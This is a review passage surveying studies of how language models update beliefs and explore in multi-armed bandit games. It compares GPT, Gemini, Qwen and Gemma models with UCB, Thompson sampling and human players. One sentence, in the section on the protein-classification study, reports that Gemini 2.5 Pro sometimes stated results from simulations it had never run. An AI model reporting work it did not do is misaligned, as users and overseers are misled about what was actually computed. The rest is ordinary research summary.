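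Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models released in 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave the 64 flips a weight close to 64, whether the flips were presented as a list or as counts. GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the list. What a model computed before answering cannot be determined from its replies. Users also cannot switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning step, so its result is weak evidence of how it would update without reasoning.

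Reasoning had a similar effect on a harder problem with a known prior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and six experiments that give evidence about a protein's class. The prompt stated the prior and how likely each result was for each class. Without reasoning, all five open models tested were far from the correct posterior. The newer ones, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, often picked the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, these newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

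A second version had no simple formula for the posterior, so the practical approach was to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this approach, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

Filbry and colleagues also found that models are more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above each of two thresholds. In separate conversations, the models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. Like the written counts, the earlier answers give the model information it would otherwise have to reconstruct.

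Writing out (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) and filling in the numbers tests a different ability from forecasting the next flip directly. It shows that a model knows the rule and can do the arithmetic, which is what matters if users will let it reason, but not that its direct forecasts weigh evidence correctly. After a stretch of reasoning, the number Qwen3-8B stated followed the record of flips with a slope of 0.84, but its token probabilities for the next flip no longer followed the record at all.

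## Do large language models explore a bandit well?

In published experiments, language models without special help mostly explore badly. Most settle on an arm too early, and a few keep trying every arm. Written reasoning, better prompts and extra training raise their reward, although much of the trained models' improvement comes from exploiting sooner. Most experiments compare the models with Thompson sampling or the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which favours little-tried arms. Neither is Bayes-optimal, so the comparisons don't measure how far a model falls short of the best possible play.

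### Early failures

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which have all long been superseded. In their main game, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Before each of 100 choices, the prompt described the game and gave the results so far.

The prompts varied in five ways, each with two options, for a total of 32 designs. The arms were either buttons or advertisements, and only some prompts included a hint about the need to explore. Past results appeared either as a list or as each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model answered with either one arm or a probability for each arm, and it did so with or without written reasoning.

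Only one set-up explored well. It used GPT-4 with the buttons, the hint, the summarised record, a single-arm answer and a repeated request to reason. The table compares it with other GPT-4 set-ups, each run ten times, and with standard rules. Reward runs from 0 (always a worse arm) to 1 (always the best arm). The last column gives the least-used arm's pulls as a fraction of an equal share.

| Agent | Median reward | Never pulled the best arm in the last 50 pulls | Use of least-used arm |
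| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm in half of its runs. When it answered with probabilities, it kept spreading its pulls across the arms, and its reward was not far above the 0.2 expected from random choice.

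The basic prompt looks better than the successful one when judged by reward alone. This is partly noise, since random payouts give the median of ten runs a standard error of about 0.1. The game is also short, so an agent that happens to settle on the best arm early does very well. When the researchers extended the basic prompt's game to 500 pulls, the agent pulled the best arm only a few times in more than 60% of runs, and reward dropped substantially.

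Even in a follow-up with 200 pulls and 40 runs, GPT-4 with the successful prompt had a median reward of 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the greedy rule. But it abandoned the best arm in only 3% of runs, while the greedy rule did so in 47%. Replacing the summary with a raw list raised GPT-4's rate to 12%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary is essential, but the rates correspond to about one run and five runs out of 40, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

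### Exploiting and exploring separately

A model may play badly because it can't tell which arm has done best so far, or because it can tell but doesn't try the others enough. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests the two abilities separately.

To test exploitation, they gave models a finished record with the same number of results for each of five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. Because the counts are equal, that arm is also the Bayes-optimal choice for a last pull if the prior treats the arms alike. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the records got longer and the averages got closer together. GPT-5-mini was right every time. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from misreading the record, which newer models can avoid in a game this simple.

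The models did less well when the best arm depended on the situation. In one task, two numbers on a screen affected the payouts of two buttons, so knowing each button's average payout was not enough. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none did better than linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to the data. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one. The run with the interpreter cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. In another task, the situations were descriptions of a room, and the payouts did not follow a straight line. Linear regression still chose correctly 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse with every method tested.

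Models were more useful for suggesting what to explore. In a film-recommendation task with 1,682 films, a language model picked ten candidates, and UCB then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. The average total reward, out of a possible 1,000, was 735 with Mistral-7B's candidates, 672 with Qwen-2.5's and 570 with random ones. The models' knowledge of films served as a good prior over the arms. UCB made all the decisions about when to give up immediate reward for information, so the result doesn't show that the models could make those decisions themselves.

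### Calculating one thing and choosing another

Nie and colleagues released BanditBench, a public set of text bandits, with their 2024 paper *EVOLvE*. They too found that models did not explore reliably, though summaries of the record helped. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues used the same text scenarios to look for the causes in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each game lasted 50 pulls.

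With ten arms and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. Most stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and favoured the best of those they had already tried.

The smallest model also tended to copy earlier choices. When one arm made up much of the record, the model chose that arm again 96% of the time, even if its rewards had been low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead.

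Schmied and colleagues then had the largest model write out the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and act on the result. It identified the highest-scoring arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and chose the highest-scoring arm it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). These two arms differ only when the model has not tried the highest-scoring arm, so the model often worked out that it should try a new arm and then chose a familiar one.

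That clearly fails to follow the rule in the prompt. It is less certain that it is also bad play, because UCB begins by trying every arm, which takes 40% of the game with 20 arms and 50 pulls.

A simplified game shows how wasteful that can be. Suppose each of 20 arms always pays the same amount, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the first of 50 pulls pays x. With 49 pulls left, trying a new arm costs x − 1/2 on average now, and raises the reward on each of the 48 later pulls by (1 − x)²/2 on average. The cost and the benefit are equal when

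x − 1/2 = 48 × (1 − x)²/2

which gives x = 0.875. A player whose first arm pays more than this should never try another. The optimal player tries about seven of the 20 arms on average.

The largest Gemma model tried about nine of 20 arms in the real experiment. Trying fewer than half of the arms is not necessarily a mistake, although seven is not the right target here because the experiment's rewards were noisy and came from a different distribution. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB with 20 arms. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game, and elsewhere treat UCB as the upper limit on performance. But a Bayes-optimal player would also take the length of the game into account, so UCB cannot be the upper limit here.

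For games with independent arms, a finite-horizon Gittins index would be a better reference.

### Training models to explore

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models by letting them reason, play and learn from their rewards. This lowered regret and added 12 percentage points to the share of arms that the 2-billion-parameter model tried. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried arm during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate 32,000 UCB games brought its regret close to UCB's.

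Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in *When Greedy Wins* and found that lower regret does not necessarily mean better exploration. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits lasting 50 pulls, then tested them for up to 300 pulls. The prompt always gave each arm's number of pulls and average reward.

For imitation, the models learned from 32,000 worked examples that calculated each arm's UCB score and chose the highest. For reinforcement learning, the researchers tried three training rewards:

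- the reward the bandit actually paid;
- the chosen arm's true average payout, rescaled so that the worst arm scored 0 and the best scored 1;
- a score of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise.

The true-average reward removes the luck in each payout. The rescaling can change the optimal policy, although Chen and colleagues say that this reward leaves it unchanged. After rescaling, a bandit whose arms differ by 0.1 counts as much as one whose arms differ by 2, so the policy with the best score may not earn the most actual reward.

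The table gives results for the larger model on bandits with normally distributed rewards, the kind it trained on.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Chose arm with best average so far | Never pulled the best arm from pull 150 on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
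| Qwen before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Trained on actual rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |

All four kinds of training greatly improved reward. But the models trained on actual rewards or on true averages earned only as much as the greedy rule over 300 pulls, and less over the first 50, so their reward alone is no evidence that they explore usefully. The models that learned from UCB did as well as UCB or slightly better.

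Chen and colleagues see the last column as a warning that training makes models give up on the best arm too soon, but each agent played only 64 games, so 9.4% is six games and UCB's 4.7% is three. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but it also never settled properly, and it earned the least.

Some of these failures would also reduce the reward very little. If the arms' true averages have a standard deviation of 1, which fits the rewards in the table, the averages of the best two arms differ by less than 0.1 in about 11% of bandits. With a reward variance of 1, telling such arms apart reliably would take about 1,600 pulls of each, so any agent with 300 pulls will sometimes settle on the second-best one.

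The model's written reasoning is better evidence of greed. Standard UCB gives each arm the score

average reward + C × √(log t / N)

where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, t is the total number of pulls and C is a constant. The model that earned rewards for matching UCB came to use a different formula in 98% of its explanations:

average reward + C × √(log(N + 1) / N)

Suppose one arm keeps averaging 1.0 and another averaged 0.3 over two early pulls. Under standard UCB with C = 0.5, the value used for the teacher, the second arm's bonus grows as the game goes on, and UCB tries the arm again at about pull 150. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the arm is pulled again, so the arm's score stays at 0.67 and the model never returns to it.

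The changed formula also predicted the model's choices better than standard UCB did. The model did not follow it exactly, partly because it made arithmetic errors. When it departed from the formula, it chose the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

This drift towards greedy choices makes sense because the model's teacher, UCB, chose the arm with the best average in 83% of its first 50 pulls. A model can therefore match most of UCB's choices by learning to pick that arm, without learning when to explore. Chen and colleagues add that the model wrote the correct formula early in training but changed it later, which they attribute to difficulty in working out which choices had earned the reward.

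Another reason may be the length of the training games, since a policy for 50 pulls should explore less than one for 300. The example prompt in the paper does not give the number of pulls left, so a model could not know that it should explore more in the longer games. Some of the greed may therefore be a reasonable response to the training task.

Imitation and reinforcement learning also failed in different ways on new kinds of bandit. A model trained on worked examples that had only yes/no rewards made systematic errors when calculating with negative rewards, and its choices often did not follow from its calculations. The model trained with rewards for matching UCB did better. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on true averages, but did with UCB as a teacher.

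These training results all come from small models. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-5.2, but only on single choices based on a finished record. So none of these experiments shows how today's strongest models would play a whole bandit game.

### What an exact optimum adds

Guiomar and Torre's comparison of people and models uses a game with an exact optimum. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased button. Only the final answer earns points, so the player has to choose informative presses but, unlike in a standard bandit, never has to give up reward to do so.

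The researchers solved the game by working backwards. The optimal player presses whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, and it is right in 67.8% of games. If the first press gives red, the probability that the button is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%, so the player presses it again if it can. If the first press gives green, the probability falls to about 6%, so the player presses a different one.

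Knowing the optimum also lets an experimenter divide a player's shortfall into two parts. Guiomar and Torre kept the evidence each player had gathered but replaced the player's final answer with the button that evidence made most probable. The loss from poor evidence is how far this ideal answer's success rate falls below the optimum, and the loss from poor inference is how far the player's own success rate falls below the ideal answer's. The table gives both losses in percentage points.

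| Player | Loss from choice of evidence | Loss from inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight reasoning models, low effort (average) | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Eight reasoning models, high effort (average) | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 |

People and high-effort models both succeed about 60% of the time. People gather nearly the best possible evidence but make mistakes using it, while the models gather worse evidence but use it well. Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort was the only model whose evidence was not significantly worse than people's.

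More reasoning cut the average inference loss by about 80% and the evidence loss by less than 40%. The amount the models wrote does not fully explain this difference, because at high effort gpt-oss-20b produced about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning per press but only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. The pattern also held in games without invalid presses, which the human version did not allow.

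The bandit studies criticise models for staying with the leading arm, but in this game staying with the leading button is optimal, and the models did it too seldom. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence. A reference rule that rewards trying neglected options, such as UCB, could have counted this as good exploration. Whether a model explores too much or too little therefore depends on the game, and the researchers tested only one set of probabilities.

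A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. In one game, gpt-oss-20b had seen five reds and two greens on button C, and three reds and one green on button A. The other two buttons had each shown one red and one green. At low effort, the model noticed only two of the five reds on C and chose C, which was wrong. At high effort, it counted every result and chose A, because 3/4 is more than 5/7.

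A was indeed the most likely to be the biased button. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one rather than an ordinary one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This gives 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 for A and 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 for C, so the posterior probability of A is 44%.

But comparing shares of red is not the Bayesian rule. A model that did this would choose a button with one red and no greens over a button with nine reds and one green, although the second is 22 times as likely to be the biased one. It would still do well in many games. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

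### Comparisons with people

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration from random exploration. Suppose two arms have given the same average reward, but a player has pulled one 20 times and the other twice. Directed exploration favours the arm pulled twice because the player knows less about it. In random exploration, the player chooses inconsistently and sometimes pulls a neglected arm by chance.

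*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) applies this distinction to standard two-armed and four-armed bandit experiments from psychology. Without written reasoning, the models used more random exploration and less directed exploration than people did. Written reasoning increased directed exploration and substantially reduced regret. In the two-armed game, where payout rates stay fixed, some reasoning models, especially Gemini, behaved much like people.

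The increase in directed exploration is a step towards optimal play, since a Bayes-optimal agent never needs to choose at random. But neither experiment compared play with an exact optimum, and similarity to people doesn't show how close a model is to optimal. In the four-armed game, for example, models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. Exploration should decline somewhat as the game nears its end, so people's steadier exploration may be the larger error.

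The models showed a clearer weakness in the four-armed game, where payouts changed over time. Players become less certain about an arm they have not tried recently, which gives them a reason to check it again. Even with reasoning, the models used almost no directed exploration and explored more at random than people did.

Training a model on human choices does not necessarily give it human skill at gathering evidence. Guiomar and Torre also tested Centaur, a pair of Llama models that other researchers had fine-tuned on records of human behaviour in psychology experiments. Both performed near chance in the button game, no better than comparable Llama models without that fine-tuning.
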